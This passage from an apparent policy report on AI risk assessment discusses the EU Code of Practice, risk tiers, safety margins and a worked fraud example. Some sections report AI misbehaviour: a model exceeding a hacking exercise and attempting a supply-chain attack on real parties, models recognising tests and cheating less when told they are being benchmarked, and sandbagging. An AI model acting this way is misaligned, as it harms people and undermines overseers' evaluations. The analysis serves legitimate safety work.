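NIST's list has the opposite weakness, because it covers only risks that already had evidence behind them in mid-2024. NIST deliberately left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. The list therefore omits loss of control, although researchers have since been able to study real incidents involving agents. Its account of biological weapons is also dated, and cites research in which language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine.

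A sensible developer would start with NIST's 12 risks, add loss of control and concentration of power from the EU Code, and then look for risks that both lists omit. For example, neither has an entry for fraud, although both cover some of the methods that fraudsters use. The risk profile for a public chatbot such as Model B should list fraud separately.

### How the same model can have different profiles

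A model's risk depends on more than its parameters. The EU Code also treats the tools a model can use, the degree of human oversight, the release method and the number of users as sources of risk. Under the Code, signatories are to consider the computing power available when the model runs, which no coverage threshold counts.

When a model can use tools, its harmful outputs can become harmful actions. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9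 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that the eventual victims trust.

Developers should not expect the same 21 percent rate among ordinary customers, who do not ask for hacking and who use the model with its safeguards on. But without an internet connection, the same model could not have reached those people at all, so a risk profile written for the disconnected version would have been wrong for the connected one.

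Giving a model more autonomy leaves people fewer chances to catch its mistakes. Suppose Model C takes a million actions a day and one in 10,000 would do harm. If a person approves every action and catches 95 percent of the harmful ones, 5 get through each day. If the developer drops the approval step to save time, all 100 get through, so the risk grows twentyfold even though the model has not changed.

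The release method determines which safeguards will last. A firm that runs a model on its own computers can block requests, close accounts and correct faults. If it publishes the parameters, it cannot do these things to copies that others run, and others can train the model to stop refusing requests. The firm should therefore assess an open-weight release as though most of its safeguards were absent.

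A larger user base brings more accidents and more people with bad intentions. If one user in 100,000 wants help with fraud, Model A's 20,000 business users probably include none, while a chatbot with 50 million users has about 500. A small user base is less reassuring for the rarest and worst harms, because a single capable user might be enough for a biological attack. Having fewer users lowers the probability of such an attack but not its severity.

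### Scenarios, outside information and tests

A useful scenario specifies who causes the harm, who suffers it, and what ability the model contributes. An example is "A criminal group uses Model B to imitate a chief executive's emails and persuade a finance employee to transfer money." From this scenario, testers know what to try and researchers know what to look up, whereas "Model B enables fraud" is too vague to test.

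Much of the information developers need is not about the model itself. Insurers and police may know how often criminals attempt this kind of fraud and how much they steal, and bank staff know where attempts usually fail. The EU Code suggests using incident databases, expert interviews, literature reviews, and studies of what other models on the market can do. It also suggests interviewing members of the public, who may notice harms that specialists overlook.

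Testing then has to show what the people in the scenario can do with the model. Developers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full abilities. Under the EU Code, testers must at least match the skills of the relevant misusers and the tools that real users will have. If the criminal group could fine-tune the model, testers should fine-tune it too. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do if somebody bypassed its safeguards.

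Weak elicitation can produce badly misleading results. Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 10 percent of independent attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but a criminal who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Thorough testing takes time, and the EU Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and test methods.

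A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, is cheap to repeat but tests the model alone. Adversarial testing can find failures that nobody thought to test for. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not, so it comes closest to measuring what a risk profile is meant to describe. These studies are slow and expensive, so a developer can justify them only for the most serious scenarios.

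### A worked example: fraud

Suppose criminals attempt the fraud in the scenario 100 times a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50 million. An attempt succeeds only if the criminals complete three steps. Tests suggest that Model B improves their chances at one of them.

| Step | Chance without Model B | Chance with Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reach an employee who can approve a large payment | 50% | 50% |
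| Convince the employee that the request is genuine | 10% | 15% |
| Move the money before a bank stops it | 20% | 20% |
| Complete all three | 1% | 1.5% |

Each percentage assumes that the criminals have completed the steps before it, so multiplying them gives the chance of success. Even if Model B convinced every employee, only 10 percent of attempts would succeed, because the criminals would still have to reach the employee and get past the bank. If banks halved the criminals' chance of getting past them, they would also halve the model's contribution.

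The developer can now separate three kinds of risk that people often confuse. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, residual risk is what remains after them, and marginal risk is what the model adds to the harm people could do without it.

| Quantity | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud without Model B | 100 × 1% × $50 million | $50 million |
| Inherent risk | 100 × 1.5% × $50 million | $75 million |
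| Marginal risk before safeguards | $75 million − $50 million | $25 million |
| Marginal risk if safeguards stop 80% of it | 20% × $25 million | $5 million |
| Residual risk | $50 million + $5 million | $55 million |

A developer that published only the residual figure of 55 million would seem responsible for fraud that would happen anyway, while publishing only the 5 million would conceal how much depends on its safeguards. If criminals bypassed them, the model's contribution would return to 25 million. The EU Code deals with this by requiring signatories to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model. Whether 5 million is acceptable is a separate decision that depends on the developer's acceptance criteria. Some developers cite low marginal risk as a reason for weaker safeguards.

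These figures look more certain than they are. The model raised the success rate by 0.5 percentage points, but suppose the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.1 to 2 points. The marginal risk before safeguards would then range from 5 million to 100 million dollars a year. With safeguards that stop 80 percent, it would range from 1 million to 20 million. If the safeguards might stop anywhere from 50 to 90 percent, the range widens to between 500,000 and 50 million.

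A developer can narrow this down by weighting each possibility by its probability. Suppose experts give a 60 percent chance to an uplift of 0.1 points, 30 percent to 0.5 points and 10 percent to 2 points. The weighted average is 0.41 points, or 20.5 million dollars a year before safeguards. Almost half of that comes from the least likely case, so a profile that reported only the most likely case, at 5 million dollars a year, would miss most of the expected harm.

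New evidence should change the weights. Suppose Model B fools most of a company's trained finance staff in a test. The experts judge that this result had a 10 percent chance if the true uplift is 0.1 points, 40 percent if it is 0.5 and 80 percent if it is 2. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying each old weight by the matching chance and scaling the results to total 100 percent gives new weights of about 23, 46 and 31 percent. The expected marginal risk rises from 20.5 million to about 43 million dollars.

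The example still leaves out the possibility that criminals will attempt fraud more often if Model B makes it cheaper. With 150 attempts a year at a 1.5 percent success rate, losses reach 112.5 million dollars, and the model's contribution rises from 25 million to 62.5 million. A test of how persuasive the model is would not reveal this increase.

### Quantitative risk modelling and its critics

Researchers have recently built much larger versions of this calculation. The procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) begins with scenarios and an estimate of risk without AI. Following a protocol designed to reduce overconfidence, experts then estimate how each number in the scenario would change if a model reached a given score on a chosen benchmark. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges, producing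 a distribution of possible losses.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to cyber attacks, using both people and language models as estimators. Its risk models cover four ways AI could increase losses: more attackers, more attacks per attacker, a better chance of success at each step, and more damage per successful attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, reports that AI increased the estimated risk across attack types, but for reasons that varied by scenario.

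An alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each factor's probability depends on the factors leading to it. One design estimates the chance that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a level that should prompt action, such as a pause in deployment, and can include the strength of defences directly. However, a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods after defenders improve theirs. The number of probabilities required also grows quickly, since a yes-or-no factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024.

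A developer does not need all this for every risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) ranks analyses from level 1, which identifies the worst case, to level 5, which gives the probability of different amounts of harm and the confidence in each estimate. Level 1 might be enough for Model A's contribution to cyber attacks if the worst case were mild. For Model C, a developer would want to get as close to level 5 as the evidence allows.

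People still dispute how close that is, and some of the most detailed criticism comes from those who build these models. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues concluded that there is no consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling for AI. That is awkward for signatories of the EU Code, which requires state-of-the-art methods without naming any. Engineers developed the underlying techniques for nuclear plants and aircraft, where they could list most of the ways a system might fail, which isn't possible with a general-purpose model.

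The inputs are weak too:

- Benchmarks indicate whether an ability exists, but not how often somebody will use it to do harm.
- Incident records depend on what companies choose to report, and they often omit whether AI played a part.
- Expert judgement is costly to collect, prone to bias, and unreliable when experts have no data to start from.

Marginal risk also becomes harder to estimate as criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, because fewer attacks happen without it and researchers lose their baseline.

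Most current risk models also treat their uncertain numbers as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Suppose a fraud has two steps, and the chance of completing each is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent. If the two uncertainties are independent, the average chance of completing both steps is 4 percent. If a generative model that is good at one step is always good at the other, the average is 5 percent, and the probability of the worst case, a 30 percent chance at both steps, doubles from a quarter to a half. A risk model with ten uncertain numbers has 45 pairs to check for dependence.

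Jackson and colleagues still favour quantitative modelling, and argue that building a model is useful even before anyone fills in the numbers because it exposes assumptions and missing evidence. At present, this is the better argument for modelling. In the fraud example, uncertainty about uplift alone changes the estimate by a factor of 20, so the developer can see where to spend its testing budget. The EU Code also accepts verbal ratings such as "moderate", but rough numerical ranges would show when one assessor uses that word for a loss of $5 million and another for a loss of $100 million.

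### What a trial with 153 novices can establish

Biological weapons are among the gravest harms on either list, and for years the evidence on this risk came mainly from written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a physical laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to leading language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet only. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off.

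For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four participants with language models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

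The models may still have helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data were consistent with anything from a small hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

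So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without language models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The result counts against a very large effect in mid-2025, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

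On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Laboratory work requires manual skill and the ability to notice what is going wrong. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A risk profile that treated scores on written tests as a direct measure of laboratory success would have overestimated the danger in 2025.

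The trial cannot establish the risk from today's models, because it tested older ones. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 only on day 28. By late 2026 the same companies had released much newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Better models could also remove some of the obstacles in the trial. For example, the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and mention newer biology tools that make fewer such errors.

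The study also tested only novices, who had four hours of training in using language models. It provides little evidence about trained biologists or about models connected to automated laboratory equipment. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, which made the tasks easier to finish than a real project carried out alone.

Developers have had to make decisions without better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is a reasonable response when estimates of the risk vary widely and the upper end is catastrophic. A small developer cannot run an eight-week trial for every model, but it can record the age of the evidence it relies on and widen its estimates accordingly.

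### When models recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use, which is harder to assume now that some models consider whether they are being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AISI on 2 December 2026, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96 percent of cases in one pre-release test. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to near the American level within months.

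A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company barely estimated how this awareness changed behaviour. Readers need to know the direction and size of the effect to correct the test results for it.

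Experiments on the effect have had mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative study in which Claude Fable 5.2 had an opportunity to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. A developer that relied on the lower figure would underestimate the rate of cheating almost fivefold.

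However, the OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its performance substantially, improving it if the description was correct and worsening it if the description was wrong. The sentence in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had such a strong effect.

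Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, but bad behaviour still deserves attention, even when a model appears to believe that its victims are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way on invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

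Test awareness does most damage to estimates of how a model tends to behave, which matter most for Model C. It has less effect on estimates of what a model can do, because a model that completes a difficult task has shown that it can, even if it suspected a test. The exception is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The EU Code requires testers to minimise this risk. For both kinds of estimate, a developer should record how often the model appeared to suspect a test, vary what it tells the model about the test's purpose, and use the less favourable result when the results differ.

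### Revising the profile after release

Some evidence about a model's risks comes only from real use. The EU Code makes monitoring part of the risk analysis, and its suggested methods include user feedback, incident reports, rewards for finding faults, and logs that protect users' privacy. Signatories also run lighter tests at points they set in advance, such as after a given amount of further training or when they add a new tool. Signatories must widen the assessment or repeat it in full if the results are worrying.

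Suppose that a year after Model B's release, insurers report 130 fraud attempts instead of 100, and a success rate of 1.3 percent. Annual losses have risen from 50 million to 84.5 million dollars. Model B's developer cannot assume its own model caused the extra 34.5 million, because criminals may have used other models or found better methods by themselves. But it can search its logs for accounts that wrote messages in the name of company executives, and compare them with the reported cases. After an open-weight release, it would have no such logs and would depend on what victims, police and insurers disclosed.

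## Setting risk tiers and deciding what is acceptable

Once a developer has a risk profile, it must decide whether to go ahead. Acceptance criteria are the stated rules for that decision, and a developer should write them before it sees any test results. A company that has just spent heavily on training has a strong incentive to find the results acceptable, and it can easily do so if it picks the standard afterwards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, count protection against this motivated reasoning among the main benefits of setting limits in advance.

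The Canadian Code has no rule on acceptable risk, so its signatories need one from elsewhere. Commitment 4 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a good place to start because it covers the criteria for acceptable risk and what happens when a model fails them.

### What the EU Code requires

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory defines risk tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, although the signatory may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk itself. "Completes at least 60 percent of these 100 hacking tasks" is measurable, but "gives serious help to attackers" is not, because two testers could disagree about what counts as serious. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes as a practical standard that several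 evaluators with access to the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that a developer always has the next tier written down before a model reaches it. Signatories also estimate when one of their models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far. This estimate makes it easier to spot a developer that has set the next tier so high that no model will reach it for years, which would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

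Tiers are compulsory for the four risks that every signatory must analyse, which include large-scale cyber attacks. For other systemic risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, as they probably are for discrimination. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that capability-based criteria are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights, because a model's performance alone does not reveal them.

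The signatory must then justify its criteria by explaining how they keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The overall risk needs separate attention because small risks add up. If five independent disasters each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, the chance that at least one happens that year is about 1 in 200. Some industries let an operator offset a higher risk in one place with a reduction elsewhere. The EU Code does not allow this, because each risk must also be acceptable on its own. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers' frameworks often omit the judgement of overall risk or leave it implicit.

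Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment from the start. The rule applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, so Model C's developer could not use the agent for its own research until it had determined that the risks were acceptable. Covering internal use is important because companies often run their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know little about how they make those decisions.

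Before release, the signatory also sends a report to the European AI Office, which supervises these providers. The report gives the signatory's reasons for proceeding and must include the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. For Model C, one such condition might be a new tool that lets the agent make payments.

The EU Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory chooses its own tiers and writes the justification, so a firm can complete every step and still set its limits too high. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template framework based largely on the Code. The template has a section for risk tiers, but METR warns that it does not believe the document reduces risks to acceptable levels (METR, 2025).

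### A worked safety margin

Suppose Model C's developer has set a cyber-attack tier that begins at a test score of 60 percent, and the model scores 48 percent, 12 points below the tier. The EU Code requires a safety margin, which must allow for changes in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, and people getting around safeguards.

The developer believes better prompting could add 10 points, because its testers had limited time and attackers will share their tricks. It expects another 5 points from six months of improvements to the model.

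| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Measured result | 48% |
| Allowance for better prompting | + 10 points |
| Allowance for six months of improvement | + 5 points |
| Score to compare with the 60% tier | 63% |

The model therefore counts as having reached the tier, so the developer must apply that tier's safeguards now. Lowering the trigger from 60 to 45 percent would have the same effect, and staff may find a fixed trigger easier to follow.

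Developers should base the allowances on records where possible. If outside testers got scores 4, 7 and 10 points higher than the company's own staff did from its last three models, 10 is a cautious allowance. Six months is a convenient period because signatories already have to describe their plans for developing the model over the next six months.

How the developer combines the allowances can decide whether the model reaches the tier. If some of the expected improvement consists of better prompting, the developer has counted that part twice, and an overlap of more than 3 points would bring the model back under the tier. Simple addition is still safer here than squaring the two allowances, adding them and taking the square root, which is a standard way to combine independent errors. That method would give 11.2 points instead of 15 and a final score of 59.2 percent, but it assumes that errors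 can cancel out, whereas better prompting and further training both push the score up.

Chance is another source of error. On a test with 100 tasks, a score of 48 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 points either way, and using four times as many tasks would halve that margin. The table also leaves out the possibility that safeguards fail, because the score measures only what the model can do. A developer whose case depends on filters that stop 90 percent of attacks should check whether the risk would still be acceptable if they stopped only 70 percent.

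A margin can be too wide. With a margin of 30 points, a model that scored 30 percent would count as dangerous, and the developer would restrict useful features for little gain in safety. A wider margin means more false alarms but fewer missed dangers, so it should be wider for a biological attack than for a harm the developer can reverse. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often include no margin. That amounts to assuming that the test found everything and that nothing will change.

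### Four ways to draw the line

The margin does not explain why the tier begins at 60 percent and not 40 or 80. Developers and regulators have four main ways to choose such a line. For fraud with Model B, they might produce these rules:

| Approach | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Add safeguards if the model's messages convince 30 percent of trained finance staff in a test |
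| Estimated-risk threshold | Release only if the model adds no more than $10 million a year to fraud losses |
| Comparison with existing technology | Release only if the model helps fraudsters no more than chatbots already on sale |
| Cost-benefit balancing | Release only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm |

Most developers of advanced models use capability thresholds, which testers can apply before release with far less guesswork than a risk estimate needs. But capability is only one driver of risk. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and gave less thought to how likely that was. A capability threshold can be too strict if other obstacles would prevent the harm, or too loose if the model has internet access, which makes the same score more worrying. A company that sets separate thresholds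 for hacking and biology may also accept far more risk in one field than in the other without noticing.

An estimated-risk threshold deals with that problem by measuring different risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars lost. It also lets developers choose the cheapest effective safeguards. However, the estimate can be very uncertain. In the earlier fraud example, Model B added about $5 million a year in losses after safeguards, which is under the $10 million limit, but the evidence was consistent with anything from $500,000 to $50 million. Using the central estimate would allow the release and using the top of the range would forbid it, so the threshold must specify which figure to use.

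When a decision depends on the risk estimate, the company also has a reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a scenario into stages and asking different assessors about each. For a biological attack, one might estimate the model's effect on acquiring a pathogen and another its effect on releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage has a harder time steering the final estimate.

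Developers can compare a new model's risk with that of existing technology without deciding how much total risk is acceptable. European transport regulators use a version of this test known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The argument for this approach is that withholding a model protects few people if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But unlike a new train, which usually replaces an old one, a new model joins those already in use, so the total risk can rise even when each new model is no worse than its rivals.

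If a company compares each model with its predecessor and accepts a 5 percent increase in risk each time, the risk will have more than doubled after 15 releases, although every release passed. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They report that developers use several baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. With a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, a company could at least see the accumulated increase.

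Of the four approaches, only cost-benefit balancing counts what people lose when a developer holds a model back. A delay to Model C might postpone a medical discovery, and a limit that ignored this could do more harm than good. The calculation is also simple. If Model C brings $2 billion a year in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, the two sides balance at an annual probability of 1 in 500. Release seems clearly justified at 1 in 10,000, where the expected harm is $100 million a year, but reckless at 1 in 100, where it is $10 billion. Nobody can currently say which of these probabilities is closest to the truth, so the approach gives no answer where the decision is hardest. It also lets large gains for customers and shareholders outweigh harm to people who never agreed to the risk.

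Koessler and colleagues recommend setting a limit on risk, using it to choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds for daily decisions. For Model B, each percentage point added to the fraudsters' success rate costs victims $50 million a year, or $10 million if safeguards stop 80 percent of the losses. With a limit of $10 million a year, the tier should begin at the test score that corresponds to a one-point increase in the success rate. If safeguards stop only half the losses, it should begin at the score for a 0.4-point increase. The developer can then explain how it set the threshold, and anyone who doubts the 80 percent figure can recalculate the threshold using a different one.

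This is the best available method, even though it has the same weakness as the estimates it relies on. Comparing the model with others is then a useful check, provided the baseline stays fixed. Whoever sets the limit should consider benefits when deciding how strict to make it, but should not use them to reopen the question after a model has failed.

### Numerical limits in hazardous industries

Other industries have had published limits on risk for decades. Koessler and colleagues collected examples from several of them:

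| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
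| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The Swiss limit for acceptable risk is 100,000 times as strict as the British one for the same number of deaths, so AI developers have no universal number to copy. Some regulators based their limits on the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving. US nuclear regulators compared their industry with coal, the competing source of electricity. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and only a few carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

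The UK nuclear limits leave a gap between "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" risk. In many industries, operators must reduce risks that fall in such a gap until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The idea grew out of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

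If a new fraud filter for Model B cost $3 million a year and prevented $1 million in expected losses, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. Under ALARP, the developer would have to install it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and a ratio of three to one probably is not if the harm is serious. Critics object that "grossly disproportionate" is vague and that the rule can discourage innovation, but ALARP offers a workable reading of the word "proportionate" in the Canadian Code. A signatory would have to keep adding safeguards for a serious risk until the next one cost far more than it was worth.

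### Whether the analogy holds without accident statistics

AI developers do not have a long enough record to calculate how often disasters occur, and a short record without disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. If 50 comparable models each ran for a year without a catastrophe, that would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an annual risk above about 6 percent per model. Showing with the same confidence that the annual risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, and by then the models in use would no longer resemble those in the original sample.

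Aviation engineers cannot observe directly whether an aircraft meets its risk limit either, because one aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. They instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts they can test and from their knowledge of how the parts interact. The more serious obstacle for AI is therefore that developers lack a comparable account of how models fail, especially when attackers are looking for the weakest point.

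The unit of measurement is also unclear. Aviation counts flight-hours and the nuclear industry counts plant-years, but a model might answer one question or run a million copies of an agent. Some forecasters expect 200 advanced models by 2030. If regulators set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per model-year, those models would together be allowed a 2 percent chance of catastrophe every year. Regulators would have to tighten the limit for each model as the number of models grew, or set a limit for the whole industry. American rocket regulators faced a smaller version of this problem with debris, toxic release and blast pressure. They replaced a limit of 30 in a million for each hazard with a combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the same total.

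Geography is a further difficulty because a model could harm people anywhere. US nuclear rules, by contrast, consider people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for risk to society.

Numerical risk limits from other fields do not transfer to catastrophic AI risks, and a developer that declared its model "safe to one in a million" would be claiming knowledge it does not have. Developers can still adopt the structure of those fields' rules by setting limits in advance, defining a level of risk that no benefit can justify, and accepting a duty to keep reducing risk even when it is below that level.

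Developers can count common harms, so a numerical limit makes sense for them, even at a small firm. For example, if reviewers check 30,000 randomly chosen answers from Model A and find no leaked document, its developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers leak one.

### Who should set the tiers

The Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in the United States, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Developers of advanced AI, unlike airlines, mostly choose their own risk limits. It makes sense to involve developers because they have the test results, learn of new abilities first, and can revise a tier within weeks when a test stops working.

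Developers also gain or lose money depending on where the line between tiers falls. In the worked example, Model C reached the tier at 63 percent. If its developer cut the allowance for better prompting from 10 points to 6, the total would be 59 percent and the extra safeguards would no longer apply. A reviewer might find 6 as plausible as 10, so the company's interest could decide which figure is used without anyone acting dishonestly.

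Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says developers have backslid on safety commitments over the past year and allegedly reinterpreted requirements they set for themselves. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for a framework that would empower the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards.

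Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the decision involves judgements about whose safety matters and how much. Regulators also have some knowledge that companies lack. Intelligence agencies know more about the number and skills of potential attackers, and a sensible tier for cyber attacks depends on both.

Not all developers resist this. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls on governments to establish safety and robustness standards and to consider legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among regulatory gaps. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has begun to address risk grading, with an appendix of principles in its *AI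 Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

There are several options between letting each company set its own risk tiers and having the government set them. In its August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposed that developers write their own frameworks and that the federal government hold them to minimum standards. A draft bill from June would instead have private organisations, licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assess whether a framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Without a public definition of "acceptable", the licensed organisations would set the standard in practice, and developers would favour the most lenient organisation. Industry bodies could also provide oversight. The research organisation RAND reviewed seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals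 and health care, and found both federal agencies and industry consortia among the overseers.

### The proposal for government hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned US proposal from November 2026, contains the clearest plan for government risk tiers. It proposes that NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would jointly set AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. It bases the scale on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels, which match laboratory precautions to the danger of the organisms being handled.

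The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for implementing them. Federal examiners inside the leading companies would then check the safeguards.

Under a common scale of risk tiers, equally dangerous models would need the same protection, whichever company built them. A developer could no longer avoid a duty by reducing its own safety margin. Buyers, insurers and courts would also have a shared standard for judging risk, and smaller firms would save the cost of designing their own tiers.

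The main objection is that the agencies would have to specify measurements that nobody has yet worked out. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the key requirements of an OpenAI blueprint relied on evaluation methods that do not yet exist, including metrics for loss of control and for AI systems that improve themselves. It expected developing these methods to take several years. The criticism applies at least as strongly to a plan to publish hazard levels for loss of control in six months. Anthropic (2026) likewise describes the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as young.

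Fixed tiers also become outdated, because a score that indicates danger today may mean little once developers have trained on similar tasks, and a safeguard that works now may fail against next year's attacks. OpenAI wants institutions that update standards as evidence changes, and warns against locking today's industry structure into law. It has an interest in flexibility because the standards would bind it, but it is right that they need updating. Biosafety levels are easier to set, because a known virus's abilities are more stable than those of an AI model, which can gain new ones when someone connects it to a web browser.

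Publication also creates problems, because developers could train their models to pass a public test and a detailed description of a dangerous capability could help attackers. The US currently avoids this for cyber capabilities through secrecy. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmarking process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But a developer cannot plan for a limit it has never seen, and the public cannot judge whether officials apply it evenly. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Agencies could avoid the problems of both publication and secrecy by publishing the levels and the required safeguards while keeping the test questions secret, as examination boards do.

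A single number for each model would also be misleading. Model C might be highly capable at hacking and poor at biology, so an overall "level 3" would require the wrong safeguards for one of them. Each risk should have its own level, as in the EU Code.

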